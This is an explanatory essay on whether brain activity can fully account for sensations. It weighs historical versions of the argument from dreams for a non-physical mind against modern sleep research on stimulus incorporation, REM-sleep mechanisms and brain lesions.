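# Whether brain activity can fully explain sensations, and the argument from dreams that it cannot

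## Sensations, brains and dreams: what the question means

A sensation is a conscious state with a felt quality, such as seeing red, hearing a tone or feeling pain. Whether the brain can fully account for such states is part of the mind–body problem, the philosophical problem of how mental life relates to the physical body. Dreams matter to this question because a dreamer seems to see and hear things while lying in a dark room with closed eyes. Some defenders of a non-physical mind conclude from this that sensation does not depend on the body, while some neuroscientists conclude that the brain can produce sensation by itself.

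### A red apple, seen and dreamed

Suppose a woman looks at a red apple on her kitchen table at noon, and dreams of a red apple that night.

At noon, light bounces off the apple, enters her eye and falls on the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back. Colour vision begins there with three types of cone cell, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. A single cone cannot identify a colour, because its response varies only in strength. The retina's ganglion cells compare the cones' outputs and send the result along the optic nerve to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* reports that one class of cells in the monkey's relay responds mainly to the difference between the long- and medium-wavelength signals. A second class responds to the difference between the short-wavelength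 signal and the sum of the other two, and a third only to brightness. A red apple stands out from green leaves mainly because of the first comparison. Mullen, Dumoulin and Hess (2008), in *Color responses of the human lateral geniculate nucleus*, scanned the same relay in people and found that it responded to red–green contrast at least as strongly as to contrast between light and dark. From the relay, signals pass to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain and on to areas that deal with colour, shape and the identity of objects, and at some point in this whole process the woman sees red.

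When she dreams of the apple at three in the morning, most of that chain is missing. No light from the apple reaches her eyes, her cones do not respond to it, and her optic nerve carries no signal about it. There may be no apple left in the house. Her brain, including her visual cortex, stays active all night. If her report at breakfast is accurate, she also experienced something round and red while asleep. Some philosophers have denied that people have experiences during dreams, so that claim needs its own evidence.

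Sleep does not cut off the senses completely. An alarm clock can still wake a sleeper, and a cold foot still sends signals to the brain. The example requires only that nothing reaches her brain from an apple, or from anything else that would make a waking person see one.

### Sensory input and brain activity

Sensory input consists of the signals that reach the brain from the sense organs. Brain activity is everything the brain does, including what it generates without those signals. Input causes some of this activity, and much confusion about dreams comes from treating the two as the same. We can infer from the woman's shut eyes that she had little visual input, but not what her visual cortex was doing.

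Experiments on waking animals separate the two. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to press different bars for different patterns, then showed each eye a different pattern at the same time. The input stayed constant, but judging by the bars they pressed, what the monkeys saw switched back and forth, as it does for people in the same situation. The philosopher David Chalmers's *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* (2000) describes the results using horizontal and vertical stripes. Most cells in V1 followed the input, so "vertical" cells kept firing while the monkey reported horizontal. In the inferior temporal cortex, further along the visual pathway, almost all the relevant horizontal cells fired and almost none of the vertical ones did, and the pattern reversed when the monkey's report changed. Brain scans of people have since found activity in V1 that follows the report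 too, so the difference between the two areas is probably less sharp than the monkey recordings suggest. Even so, the same signals from the eyes occurred with different activity later in the visual pathway, and with a different experience.

Conversely, when the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the exposed brains of awake patients with electrodes, some reported lights, sounds or tingling that had no source in their eyes, ears or skin. Dreams would be a naturally occurring case of the same kind if the sleeping brain starts the relevant activity itself.

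### What "sensation" covers

The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like to have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* gives the example of a customer in a paint shop who looks at a bright turquoise patch and then at a dull brown one. What it is like to see the turquoise differs from what it is like to see the brown, so the two experiences differ in phenomenal character. In the woman's case, phenomenal character is how red looks to her, as distinct from the wavelengths involved or her ability to say the word "red".

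Neither definition mentions a cause, so if the dreamed apple looked red to the woman, she had a sensation of red, whatever caused it. The definitions also leave open whether felt qualities are physical. Philosophers often call felt qualities "qualia", and a few define qualia as non-physical. A philosopher who says there are no qualia may therefore be denying only that felt qualities are non-physical, and may agree that the woman had a sensation of red.

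### The main positions

Physicalism is the view that everything, including sensation, is physical or is settled by the physical facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates what "settled by" means with the philosopher David Lewis's example of pictures made of dots. Two such pictures cannot differ in how symmetrical or cluttered they are unless their dots differ somewhere. Likewise, physicalists hold that two worlds identical in every physical detail could not differ in what anyone feels.

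The identity theory, which U.T. Place and Herbert Feigl put forward in the 1950s, is a more specific form of physicalism. It holds that sensations are brain processes. In *Sensations and brain processes*, Smart (1959) compares them with lightning, where the flash is the electrical discharge and not something additional to it. On this view, the woman's experience of red in her dream is a process in her sleeping brain. Many physicalists hold a looser view because they want to allow that creatures with very different nervous systems could feel the same pain.

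Dualism is the view that mind and body are both real and differ in kind. According to its older form, substance dualism, the mind is a thing in its own right. Most substance dualists have thought it could exist without a body.

Interactionism is the dualist view that the mind and brain affect each other. Light from the apple affects the woman's brain, her brain affects her mind, and her wish to eat the apple moves her hand. Its main rival among dualists is epiphenomenalism, the view that the brain affects the mind but the mind does not affect the brain.

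According to property dualism, there is no separate soul, but the brain has both physical properties, such as mass and electrical charge, and non-physical ones, such as what it is like to see red.

None of these is a fringe view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 51 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about consciousness and 22 per cent towards dualism. Another 8 per cent chose panpsychism, roughly the view that the things physics describes are themselves partly or wholly mental.

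### Neural correlates of consciousness

Neuroscientists can look for the brain activity that goes with a sensation without choosing among these positions. They look for a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC), which is the smallest set of neural events sufficient for a given conscious experience. This definition comes largely from Chalmers. In *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”*, Fink (2016) calls it widely accepted but argues that it may be unsatisfactory. Kleiner (2025), in *On the Logic of Measuring Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, still starts from it as the canonical definition.

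"Sufficient" means that whenever those events occur, so does the experience, though the experience might also occur without them. Chalmers imagines two brain systems, either of which is enough for pain when it enters the right state. Both would count as correlates of pain, so finding one inactive would not prove that the person felt no pain. The experience of red might also have more than one correlate. Seeing a red apple and dreaming of one could share a correlate, or each could have its own.

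The word "smallest" is needed because the total state of the woman's brain at noon is also sufficient for her seeing red, but it includes the activity that keeps her upright and breathing. To find the correlate, a researcher has to exclude any activity that can be removed while leaving the rest sufficient.

Taken literally, that stripping would go too far. Chalmers remarks that almost nobody believes an inferior temporal cortex in a jar would have visual experiences if someone put it into the right state. He therefore separates the core correlate from the background conditions it needs in order to work, such as connections to the rest of a functioning brain. A claim that some activity is sufficient for seeing red nearly always means that it is sufficient given such a background and the actual laws of nature. A dualist and a physicalist can agree about every correlate and still disagree about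 whether the same activity could conceivably occur without any experience.

Identifying a sensation's neural correlate also requires a range of cases. In ordinary daylight, activity in the retina, V1 and the inferior temporal cortex varies with what a person sees, because each passes signals to the next, so these cases don't show which area matters most. Researchers need unusual cases, such as dreams, to distinguish their roles. If the woman has the same experience of red in a dream, with no apple-driven activity in her retina, then her retina's activity at noon was probably an earlier cause of the experience, and the correlate is later in the visual pathway.

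Some correlates would mark a person's overall state, such as being awake or dreaming, while others would mark the content of the experience, such as a horizontal line or a red apple. A researcher might therefore be able to tell reliably from a recording that the woman is dreaming, but not whether she is dreaming of an apple.

### Correlation, causation, identity and explanation

Suppose researchers found a pattern of brain activity that occurred whenever people dreamed of something red, and never otherwise. One could then make at least four different claims, and writers on dreams often switch between them without saying so.

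The researchers would have a correlation, meaning that two things go together across many cases. Strictly, the correlation would be between recordings and reports, since only the dreamer has access to the dream.

Causation is a stronger claim and has a direction. Bright light narrows the pupils and also produces a feeling of glare, so the two occur together although neither causes the other. To show that brain activity causes a sensation, it helps to change the activity and see whether the sensation changes, as Penfield did with his electrodes.

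Identity is a different relation from both. Smart points out that footprints can be correlated with a burglar, but Bill Sikes the burglar cannot be correlated with himself. If the sensation is the brain process, people know one thing in two ways, much as they knew Venus as the Morning Star and the Evening Star before they learned that these were the same planet. A thing cannot cause itself either, so the common phrase "the brain produces sensations" is ambiguous. An interactionist can read it causally, but an identity theorist has to read it more loosely, as saying that the sensation is something the brain does.

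Explaining a sensation takes more than identifying the brain activity that causes it, or even showing that the two are identical. Doctors knew for decades that aspirin relieved headaches before anyone could say how. Similarly, someone might know that certain brain activity causes a sensation of red, or even be persuaded that the activity is the sensation, and still not see why it feels the way it does, or why it feels like anything at all. Chalmers therefore treats three questions as separate: what a correlate is, what it would explain, and whether consciousness reduces to it.

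### Sleep stages and the EEG

Most recordings of sleepers come from the electroencephalogram (EEG). Electrodes on the scalp pick up small changes in voltage, which arise when very large numbers of brain cells are active together. The EEG tracks these changes millisecond by millisecond, but it shows much less precisely where in the brain they come from, and it cannot pick out single cells like those Logothetis recorded.

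Using this method, researchers in the 1950s discovered that sleep has a structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015), a sleeper first enters non-rapid eye movement (NREM) sleep, which includes a deep stage with slow, high-voltage waves. Periods of rapid eye movement (REM) sleep follow, with fast, low-voltage waves much like those of a waking person. During REM sleep, the eyes dart about under the lids and the muscles lose almost all their tone, so a dreamer who reaches for an apple generally stays still in bed. People report dreams after waking from either kind of sleep, but more often from REM, so REM sleep is a sign of dreaming but can't be used to define it.

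### Descartes' question and the argument from dreams

The best-known use of dreams in philosophy is probably René Descartes's, which had a different purpose. In the *Meditations* (1641), he observes that he has often been convinced he was sitting by the fire when he was asleep in bed. He concludes that if he cannot rule out that he is dreaming now, he cannot be certain of what his senses tell him. This argument concerns whether he can know the fire is there, not what a dream is made of, so a physicalist may find it powerful and a dualist may think it easily answered. Even doubting whether one has a body does not show that one could see red without a brain. The argument from dreams assumes that people can tell in the morning that they were dreaming, and concerns what must be true of sensation if they could see red during the night with no red thing before them. The two arguments are easily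 confused because Descartes was also the most famous dualist, and because both assume that a dream is something the sleeper experiences at the time.

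## The argument from dreams and its three versions

For at least eighteen hundred years, writers have cited dreams as evidence of a soul. Most of them began with the observation that a sleeper lies still with closed eyes, yet in the morning describes a busy night. They concluded that something other than the body had been active. Others reached a similar conclusion from different facts about dreams. It helps to consider these arguments separately, because an objection that defeats one may not apply to another.

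### A resting body and an active soul

In *A Treatise on the Soul*, written in Carthage around 210, Tertullian starts from the claim that the body needs sleep but the soul does not. He writes that "the soul, disdaining a repose which is not natural to it, never rests", and that it uses limbs of its own at night because the body's limbs are no help to it. He compares the dreamer to a gladiator without weapons or a charioteer without horses, who goes through every motion of the contest but changes nothing. Nobody deserves punishment for a dreamed crime, because the deeds are unreal, but Tertullian insists that dreamers feel real joy and alarm.

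Tertullian probably meant the limbs literally, since he argues elsewhere in the same work that the soul is a kind of body. He thought dreams revealed a soul in perpetual motion, and he took this as a sign that the soul was divine and immortal, but he was not offering dreams as evidence for anything non-physical.

About a century later, Athanasius distinguished the mind from the senses more sharply in *Against the Heathen*. He argues that the hand can grasp a sword by the blade and the mouth can taste poison, but neither can tell that these things are harmful, so something else must judge what the senses deliver. He likens the senses to the strings of a lyre and the intelligence to the musician. He finds confirmation in dreams, in which a man "moves inwardly" while his body lies asleep, visiting other countries and meeting people he knows. Athanasius argues that only a rational soul could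 do this.

In *Of the Soul and Its Origin*, Augustine invites his opponent, a young man named Vincentius Victor, to fall asleep and see for himself. Victor will talk in his dream while his tongue is silent, and Augustine tells him that "your eyes will be shut, but your soul will be awake". Augustine concedes that the limbs on the bed will still be alive, so the soul has not left the body, and this limits how much the dream can prove.

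The Indian philosopher Shankara, probably in the eighth century, used dreams against opponents much closer to modern physicalists. These were the Charvakas, a school of materialists who held that consciousness is a quality of the body. According to *Brahma Sutras (Shankara Bhashya)*, an English edition of the text Shankara was commenting on, they compared consciousness to the power to intoxicate, which a mixture can have even though none of its ingredients has it alone. Their evidence was that nobody finds consciousness without a body.

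In Thibaut's English translation, *Brahma Sutras (Shankaracharya)* (1890), Shankara replies that people see things when there is a lamp and fail to see them when there is none, yet nobody concludes that seeing is a quality of the lamp. The body may likewise aid perception without being what perceives. He then argues that perception does not always need even this aid, since in dreams "we have manifold perceptions while the body lies motionless".

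The lamp comparison is the stronger part of this reply. Two things can occur together without one being a property of the other, and that would be true even if nobody ever dreamed. Shankara offers dreams as a case where perception continues without the body's help, but a dreamer's body is still present, even if it is motionless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śaṅkara* describes his position as a radical nondualism, on which the core of each self is pure consciousness and is identical with the single reality behind all things. He was therefore not defending dualism in the Western sense.

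### Butler's comparison with spectacles

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and later a bishop, used dreams in a longer and more careful argument that people may well survive death. It appears in *Of a Future Life*, the opening chapter of his *Analogy of Religion* (1736). Butler reasons that things generally continue as they are unless something changes them. People can perceive and act up to the moment of death, so they probably keep those powers afterwards unless death destroys them. He adds that nobody knows that it does, because people observe only what happens to flesh, skin and bones.

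Butler compares eyes with spectacles to answer the obvious objection that the powers of perception and movement belong to the flesh and bones. Glasses bend light and pass it on, and nobody supposes that they see anything. Optical experiments show that the eye also bends light and passes it on. Butler infers that people see with their eyes "in the same sense as we see with glasses", and that nothing about the eye suggests that it perceives. He extends the comparison to touch, since people can feel a solid object through something they hold in the hand. He also applies it to movement. If a lame man decides to walk somewhere next week with a staff, his feet have no more part in that decision than the staff has, and if he loses a leg, he can walk on an artificial one.

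Butler then offers two confirmations. The first is that people who have lost sense organs remain the same people. The second is that dreams reveal a power nobody would otherwise have suspected, to perceive things "without our external organs of sense" as vividly as we do by day. Dreams support his argument better than injuries do. A man who goes blind survives the loss of his eyes but no longer sees, which might suggest that the seeing was in the eyes, whereas a dreamer goes on seeing, or doing something very like it, while his eyes are not in use.

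Butler is cautious about how much this proves. He claims only that every part of the visual machinery examined so far passes things along and shows no sign of perceiving them, not that anyone has traced it all the way to whatever does the seeing. He also allows that the perceiver might be a speck of matter, as long as it is no bigger than the elementary particles, which he thought no natural force could break up. Much of this is compatible with physicalism, and modern physiology supports Butler's view of the eye. When Logothetis's monkeys switched from reporting one pattern to reporting the other, the signals from their eyes had not changed.

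Having argued that limbs and sense organs are not the person, Butler concludes, on weaker grounds, that there is no reason to identify the person with any "internal systems of matter" either, which would include the brain. People survive the loss of legs and eyes, but he has no case of someone surviving the loss of a brain. He points out that the body constantly sheds and replaces its matter, so everyone has already lost much of a body without harm, and he sees no reason why losing it all at once should be different. But a regiment can replace every soldier over twenty years and remain the same regiment, while it would cease to exist if it lost them all in one afternoon. Death differs from gradual replacement because it does not preserve the way the parts work together.

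### The three versions, step by step

None of these writers set out his reasoning as numbered premises. What they share, the inference from a quiet body and closed senses, is the *input version* of the argument:

1. Dreamers have sensations.
2. No sensory input reaches them while they dream.
3. Therefore, sensation does not need present sensory input.
4. If sensation does not need present sensory input, it does not depend on the body.
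5. Therefore, sensation does not depend on the body.

If the first two premises are true, it follows that sensation can occur without present input. The argument then depends on the claim in the fourth line that sensory input is the body's only contribution to sensation. The early writers do not argue for this claim, but infer the soul's independence directly from the sleeper's stillness.

Augustine has another argument that does not depend on closed eyes. Victor had pictured the soul as a body with limbs, no larger than the outer body that contains it, and people do appear to themselves with limbs in dreams. Augustine replies that if those limbs were bodily, then the mountain a dreamer climbs would be a real mountain, and the tree he rests under would have real wood. Nobody believes that. Augustine concludes that dreamed things are not bodies and that the soul which holds them is not one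 either. He adds that a soul the size of a body would have no room for such vast objects, which is a poor argument, since a photograph of a mountain fits in a wallet. The main thought is harder to dismiss: there seems to be something in front of the dreamer, and no physical thing for it to be. For a woman who dreams of a red apple, this *object version* runs:

1. The dreamer is aware of something red.
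2. Whenever someone is aware of something red, there is a red thing of which she is aware.
3. If that red thing were physical, it would be in her bedroom or in her brain.
4. There is no such red thing in her bedroom or in her brain.
5. Therefore, she is aware of a red thing that is not physical.

To conclude that the mind is non-physical, one must also hold that only a non-physical mind could contain the red thing a person dreams of. But the argument depends mainly on its second line, that dreaming of a red thing requires a red thing to exist. In the twentieth century, believers in sense data accepted something close to this. Sense data are supposed to be private objects that really have the colours and shapes a person seems to see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dreaming, Bertrand Russell appealed to dreams to defend them. Physicalists usually reject the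 second line because they think dreaming of a red thing no more requires a red thing than fearing a ghost requires a ghost.

The *content version* is much younger, because it relies on recordings of the brain. Its best-known source is John Eccles, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1963 for his work on nerve cells and was a committed dualist. Eccles, in *The Effect of Silent Thinking on the Cerebral Cortex*, an undated lecture whose latest references are from 1986, adopts the philosopher Karl Popper's division between World 1, which is matter and energy, and World 2, which is subjective experience. He gives dreams as a test of the division. The scenery of a dream is nowhere in World 1, although the dreamer takes it to be there. Eccles grants that things happen in the dreamer's brain at the same time, but he holds that these give "no evidence of the content of the dream as recounted on awakening".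 He leaves the rest of the reasoning unstated, but it needs something like this:

1. Recordings of a dreaming brain show activity, but not what the person is dreaming.
2. If a dream were nothing more than brain activity, recordings of that activity would show what the person is dreaming.
3. Therefore, a dream is something more than brain activity.

This version of the argument depends on its second premise, which is doubtful for any recording that captures only part of what the brain does. An electricity meter outside a cinema shows that a film is running but not which film, because it measures only the total power used.

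Eccles's own lecture shows how coarse the methods of the time were. Its main evidence comes from scans in which Per Roland and colleagues measured brain blood flow with 254 detectors on one side of the head. The scans could not separate points much less than a centimetre apart, and each took about 45 seconds. Even so, they distinguished between people silently subtracting threes from fifty, people running through every second word of a jingle, and people imagining a walk through their own streets. The imagined walk engaged visual areas even though the subjects' eyes were closed. These people were awake, so the scans do not contradict what Eccles said about dreams. But they do make it risky to treat the lack of a signal in a recording as proof that there was no brain activity to record. Later researchers have tested his first premise directly on sleepers.

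### Water, sounds and pressure in dreams

The input version also has a factual premise, that no sensory input reaches a dreamer. Taken literally, this is false, and experimenters have spent decades studying how much input does reach dreamers.

In 1958 the sleep researchers William Dement and Edward Wolpert sprayed cold water on the bare skin of twelve people in REM sleep. The sleepers stayed asleep in 33 trials, and in 42 per cent of these they had a dream with water in it, according to *Lucid dream induction by visual and tactile stimulation* (Paul, Schädlich and Erlacher, 2014). They described sudden rain, a leaking roof or someone squirting them. A tone appeared in 9 per cent of dreams, and flashes of light appeared in 23 per cent, as lightning, shooting stars or a sudden fire.

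*Influencing dreams through sensory stimulation* (Salvesen, Capriglia and colleagues, 2024) reviews 51 publications on experiments of this kind. Tore Nielsen and colleagues, who inflated blood-pressure cuffs on sleepers' limbs, reported some of the highest figures. In one of their studies, more than 80 per cent of the dreams that followed contained the pressure in recognisable form. When they tightened the cuff to the threshold of pain, 13 of 42 dreams contained pain. But sleepers do not always dream that the squeezed leg is their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one who dreamed of strange shoes and another who saw a vehicle run over somebody else's leg.

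Sounds undergo similar changes. Carr, Haar and colleagues (2020), in *Dream engineering*, quote a sleeper who dreamed of being in a supermarket and heard the laboratory's beeps as phone messages with instructions to buy biscuits. Some results in the 2024 review suggest that such people may have half woken up. In one experiment, electric pulses to sleepers' wrists entered dreams more often if the EEG also showed alpha activity, a rhythm typical of people resting awake with their eyes closed.

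Other results point the opposite way. In one experiment, sleepers were told to breathe in deeply whenever they noticed a beep. They did so in 50 per cent of trials in which the beep left a trace in a dream, and in 79 per cent of trials in which it didn't. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that sleepers whose dreams absorb a sound are simply closer to waking.

Vision matters most to the dreamed apple, but the evidence there is thinner. In one experiment, people slept with their eyes taped open while the experimenters held lit objects in front of them. None of the 30 dreams clearly contained the object, and attempts to match dreams to objects did no better than chance, though up to four dreams may have contained the light. So even when sleepers' eyes are open, their visual dreams do not consist mainly of what is in front of them.

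All these percentages should be treated with caution. Salvesen and colleagues scored the studies for quality, and the average was 13 out of 25. The typical study had about 17 participants, and most did not define what counts as a stimulus entering a dream. Many compared dreams with and without the stimulus. For instance, themes of travel and streets occurred in about 24 per cent of dreams after traffic noise and 4 per cent of dreams without it. Others had no adequate comparison, so they may have counted dreams, such as dreams of rain, that would have occurred without the stimulus.

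In *Investigating the transfer of physical stimuli to the dreamed body*, Peters, Poehlmann and colleagues (2026) built that comparison into every part of their experiment. They studied 24 people in REM sleep, using three kinds of stimulation: a current that bent the fingers, a current behind the ears that produced a feeling of swaying, and a vibration at the wrist. In other REM periods they left the equipment in place but inactive. Raters then scored 120 dream reports without knowing which condition each came from.

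They found no reliable difference. Arm movements occurred in 18 per cent of dreams after the current to the forearm and in 31 per cent without it. Balance featured in 10 per cent of dreams after the swaying current and in 12 per cent without it. One participant who had received no vibration dreamed of holding a microphone with a vibrating, "electronic" feel. Without the inactive condition for comparison, such a dream would have been counted as an effect of the vibration.

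The experiment was too small to show that such stimuli have no effect. Touch sensations in the arm occurred in 27 per cent of dreams after the current to the forearm and 12 per cent without it, but the 27 per cent was only three dreams out of eleven. Peters and colleagues also left out 45 reports because the sleepers had woken during the trial, and some of them may have been the people who felt the stimulation most. It is reasonable to conclude that outside stimuli enter some dreams, and that the older percentages probably overstate how often.

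The sleeper's body is another source of input. Muscles twitch during REM sleep, and Carr and colleagues argue that signals from these twitches help to shape dreams. They describe a patient with a disorder that makes sleepers act out their dreams. He appeared to "smoke" the sensor clipped to his finger. On their view, the dreaming brain and the sleeping body affect each other. So no ordinary dreamer is a mind or a brain cut off from all input.

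### From closed eyes to a non-physical mind

A defender of the input version can replace the claim that no input reaches a dreamer with the weaker claim that dreamers often receive no input that matches what they seem to perceive. The experiments do not refute this weaker claim. Water on the skin may explain the wetness in a dream of a leaking roof, but not how the ceiling looks. In the nineteenth century, the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt suggested that dreams arise largely from present sensations that the sleeper misinterprets. Even if he was right, a dreamer who misinterprets a cold foot as a red apple has a sensation of red without any signal from something red.

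The input version refutes the view that a person can have a sensation only while the sense organs are delivering signals of the matching kind. This counts against anyone who thinks seeing happens in the eye. But the input version does not show that sensation can occur without past input. Carr and colleagues describe dreams as drawing on both recent and remote memories, and Augustine similarly held that the images in dreams come from the depths of memory, where people have stored them while awake.

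This result does not imply dualism without a further premise. An unplugged laptop keeps running, but that does not show that it runs without electricity, because it has a battery. Similarly, someone who argues from missing sensory input to a non-physical mind has to show either that brain activity is also missing during dreams, or that it is present but not enough to explain the sensations in them.

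The first option would have seemed natural to Tertullian and Athanasius, who could see that a sleeper's body was at rest and had no way to find out that the brain was active. But centuries earlier, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle had explained dreams by movements in the sense organs that continue after the original stimulus has gone. He was wrong about where the activity occurs, but he had seen that a body can be active without present input. EEG recordings of REM sleep, which resemble those of waking, have since ruled out the first option. Eccles, who knew those recordings, did not use the input version.

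Butler cites sleep and fainting to show that a power can exist while its owner cannot use it, but fainting raises a further difficulty for the argument from dreams. Someone who has fainted lies still with closed eyes, as a dreamer does, yet usually perceives nothing. If perception needed only an active soul, as Tertullian believed, the soul should be able to perceive in both cases, even with the senses closed. The natural explanation for the difference is that fainting interrupts the brain's blood supply and dreaming does not. A dualist can reply, as interactionists do, that perception requires both the soul and the brain, but that gives up the claim that dreams show the soul perceiving without the body.

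The remaining option is to say that brain activity is present but not enough, which may be true. Butler could treat the brain, like the eyes, as a pair of spectacles, with the perceiver still further in, and an ordinary dream would neither contradict nor support him. His comparison was persuasive for the eyes because people can lose the use of them, in blindness or in sleep, and we can look at what remains. But the brain stays in use throughout a dream, so the absence of sensory input cannot show that the brain's activity is insufficient. A dualist has to establish that on other grounds, such as the nature of the dreamed red or a failure to find the dream's content in the brain.

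## The physicalist position: the sleeping brain produces the sensation

Physicalists can agree with Butler that people have vivid sensations while their eyes are shut, but they think the sleeper's own brain produces them. Nir and Tononi (2010), in *Dreaming and the brain*, write that dreams show the human brain can "generate an entire world of conscious experiences by itself". The neuroscientist Christof Koch concludes in Scientific American's *Dream States* (2010) that the brain alone is enough for consciousness, since people dream in the dark, motionless and out of touch with their surroundings.

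When stated this briefly, the argument has a gap similar to the one in the input version, because a dualist can hold that a soul is active alongside the brain all night. Physicalists therefore need evidence that brain activity determines what a dreamer sees and feels. Some of this evidence comes from healthy sleepers, and some from people with damaged brains, lost limbs or failing eyes.

### How REM sleep begins, and why the dreamer lies still

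REM sleep starts in the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. Two groups of cells there inhibit each other, so when one is active the other is silent. According to *REM sleep behavior disorder* (2023), the cells active in REM sleep probably include one cluster that produces the fast, wake-like EEG and another that paralyses the muscles.

The brain's chemistry changes too. In waking life, acetylcholine, noradrenaline, serotonin and histamine together keep the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, active. Nir and Tononi explain that in REM sleep acetylcholine does this without the others. At least in mice, the cells that release acetylcholine also help to cause the shift into REM sleep. *Neural circuits and emotional processing in rapid eye movement sleep* (2025) reports that mice can pass from NREM into REM sleep when researchers use light to switch on these cells in the brainstem.

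*Narcolepsy as an immune-associated hypothalamic encephalopathy* (2026) describes how the paralysis arises. Brainstem cells excite inhibitory cells lower down, in the medulla and spinal cord, which quieten the motor neurons that make muscles contract. This process fails in people with REM sleep behaviour disorder, so they thrash about in bed. Koch mentions in Scientific American that such people may move their legs and later report a dream of walking. The sleeping brain therefore seems to produce real commands to move, which normally do not reach the muscles.

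Researchers have revised parts of this account. An earlier model put acetylcholine cells on one side of the switch and serotonin and noradrenaline cells on the other. *The Ponto-Geniculo-Occipital (PGO) Waves in Dreaming* (2023) reports that this arrangement may not be enough to produce REM sleep, and adds other brainstem cells, the hypothalamus and parts of the forebrain. Much of the evidence about the anatomy comes from animals. According to *Pathophysiology of REM sleep behaviour disorder* (2026), neurologists who proposed a framework for the human disorder in 2007 had to assume that people's brainstems were comparable to those of animals.

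### Why so little of the world gets in

For a long time, the standard explanation for why sleepers barely perceive the outside world was that the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, blocks sensory signals during sleep. Nir and Tononi give two reasons to doubt this. The first cortical areas to receive sensory signals respond in REM sleep much as they do in waking. And smells reach the cortex without passing through the thalamus, yet they rarely appear in dreams as smells.

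Recordings from inside the human brain have since strengthened the case against the idea that a closed gate keeps sounds out of the sleeping brain. Hayat, Marmelshtein and colleagues (2022) studied 13 people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to monitor them. In *Reduced neural feedback signaling despite robust neuron and gamma auditory responses*, they describe playing clicks, words and music through a bedside speaker while the patients were awake and asleep. Brain cells that responded to the sounds fired only about 17 per cent less strongly in REM sleep than in waking, and about 28 per cent less strongly in NREM sleep. In the primary auditory cortex, NREM sleep made no reliable difference to the response.

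In a waking person, a sound also weakens the brain rhythms between 10 and 30 cycles per second. This response changed much more, shrinking by about two thirds in REM sleep. Hayat and colleagues think it reflects feedback, the signals that later areas send back to earlier ones, and they suggest that people need this feedback to hear a sound consciously. They inferred this from the rhythms, and the patients did not report what they heard. If they are right, weaker feedback would explain how a sound can reach a sleeper's cortex without affecting the dream.

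Work on mice suggests that the disconnection also comes and goes. Muller, Filipchuk and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Layer 2/3 Cortical Sound Processing in Slow Wave Sleep*, recorded hundreds of auditory cells at once while playing 60 different sounds. In NREM sleep, the cells sometimes responded fully to a sound and sometimes failed as a group to respond. Overall, their response fell to about half its waking level, but a computer program could still identify the sound from their activity, with accuracy about 15 per cent lower. Under anaesthesia, its accuracy fell to less than a third. The mice had too little REM sleep for the same analysis, so the result may not apply to the stage in which people dream most.

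People with narcolepsy can have attacks of cataplexy, in which their muscles go limp while they remain aware of their surroundings. In dogs with narcolepsy, brain chemistry during an attack resembles that of REM sleep, except that histamine stays as high as in waking. Nir and Tononi suggest that histamine may be what lets outside events into experience, though they regard the dreamer's disconnection from the world as an unsolved paradox. Whatever the mechanism, the dreamer's experience is more cut off from the world than her brain is, since her brain still receives outside signals but makes little use of them.

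### Which parts of the brain a dream needs

In the 1990s researchers began to map the sleeping brain with positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer to measure blood flow or sugar consumption. They found that the brain as a whole uses about as much energy in REM sleep as in waking. Nir and Tononi pooled four of these studies. Visual areas beyond the primary visual cortex (V1) were strongly active in REM sleep, as were the amygdala and anterior cingulate cortex, which play a large part in emotion, and the hippocampus, which plays a large part in memory. Much of the outer frontal cortex was less active than in waking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists motor areas as active. This pattern fits the typical dream, in which people see, move and feel afraid but seldom question impossible events such as flying.

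However, the match is loose. Between 25 and 30 per cent of reports from REM sleep contain no emotion, although the brain's emotional areas are generally active in REM sleep. PET also averages activity over long stretches of sleep, so these studies describe a sleep stage rather than an individual dream. To go further, researchers need recordings that distinguish dreaming from dreamless sleep.

Brain damage gives more specific evidence. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms asked 361 neurological patients about their dreams. Most of those who had stopped dreaming altogether had damage near the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, a region that also supports mental imagery in waking life. A smaller group had damage to nerve fibres deep in the frontal lobes. Surgeons used to cut these fibres in people with schizophrenia, and 70 to 90 per cent of those patients complained afterwards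 that they had stopped dreaming. Memory loss does not seem to explain this, since patients who report no dreams are no more likely than others to have memory disorders.

Smaller injuries remove single features from dreams. People who lose the ability to recognise faces also stop dreaming of them, and damage to the cortical area for colour removes colour from both dreams and waking sight. If the woman with the apple had damage to her colour area, she would probably see a grey apple on her table and dream of a grey one too. Damage to V1 would blind her to the apple on the table, yet Nir and Tononi report that patients with V1 damage still have vivid dreams. So the dreamed red seems to need the colour area but not the whole visual pathway that leads to it.

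An injury can disturb many things at once, so experiments that alter brain activity in healthy sleepers are helpful. Peters and colleagues describe earlier work in which a weak electric current over the motor cortex on both sides of the head reduced reports of dreamed movement but did not change reports of dreamed touch or balance. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that the soul dreams without the body's help, though an interactionist would also expect the brain to affect dreams in this way.

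Researchers disagree about where a dream begins. The psychiatrist Allan Hobson argued that bursts of activity from the brainstem excite the visual cortex, and that higher brain areas turn the result into a story. Solms's patients are a problem for this theory. Koch writes in Scientific American that people whose pons, a part of the brainstem, has been destroyed no longer have REM sleep, yet only one in 26 of them reports a loss of dreaming. L-dopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, makes dreams more vivid without changing the cycle of REM sleep.

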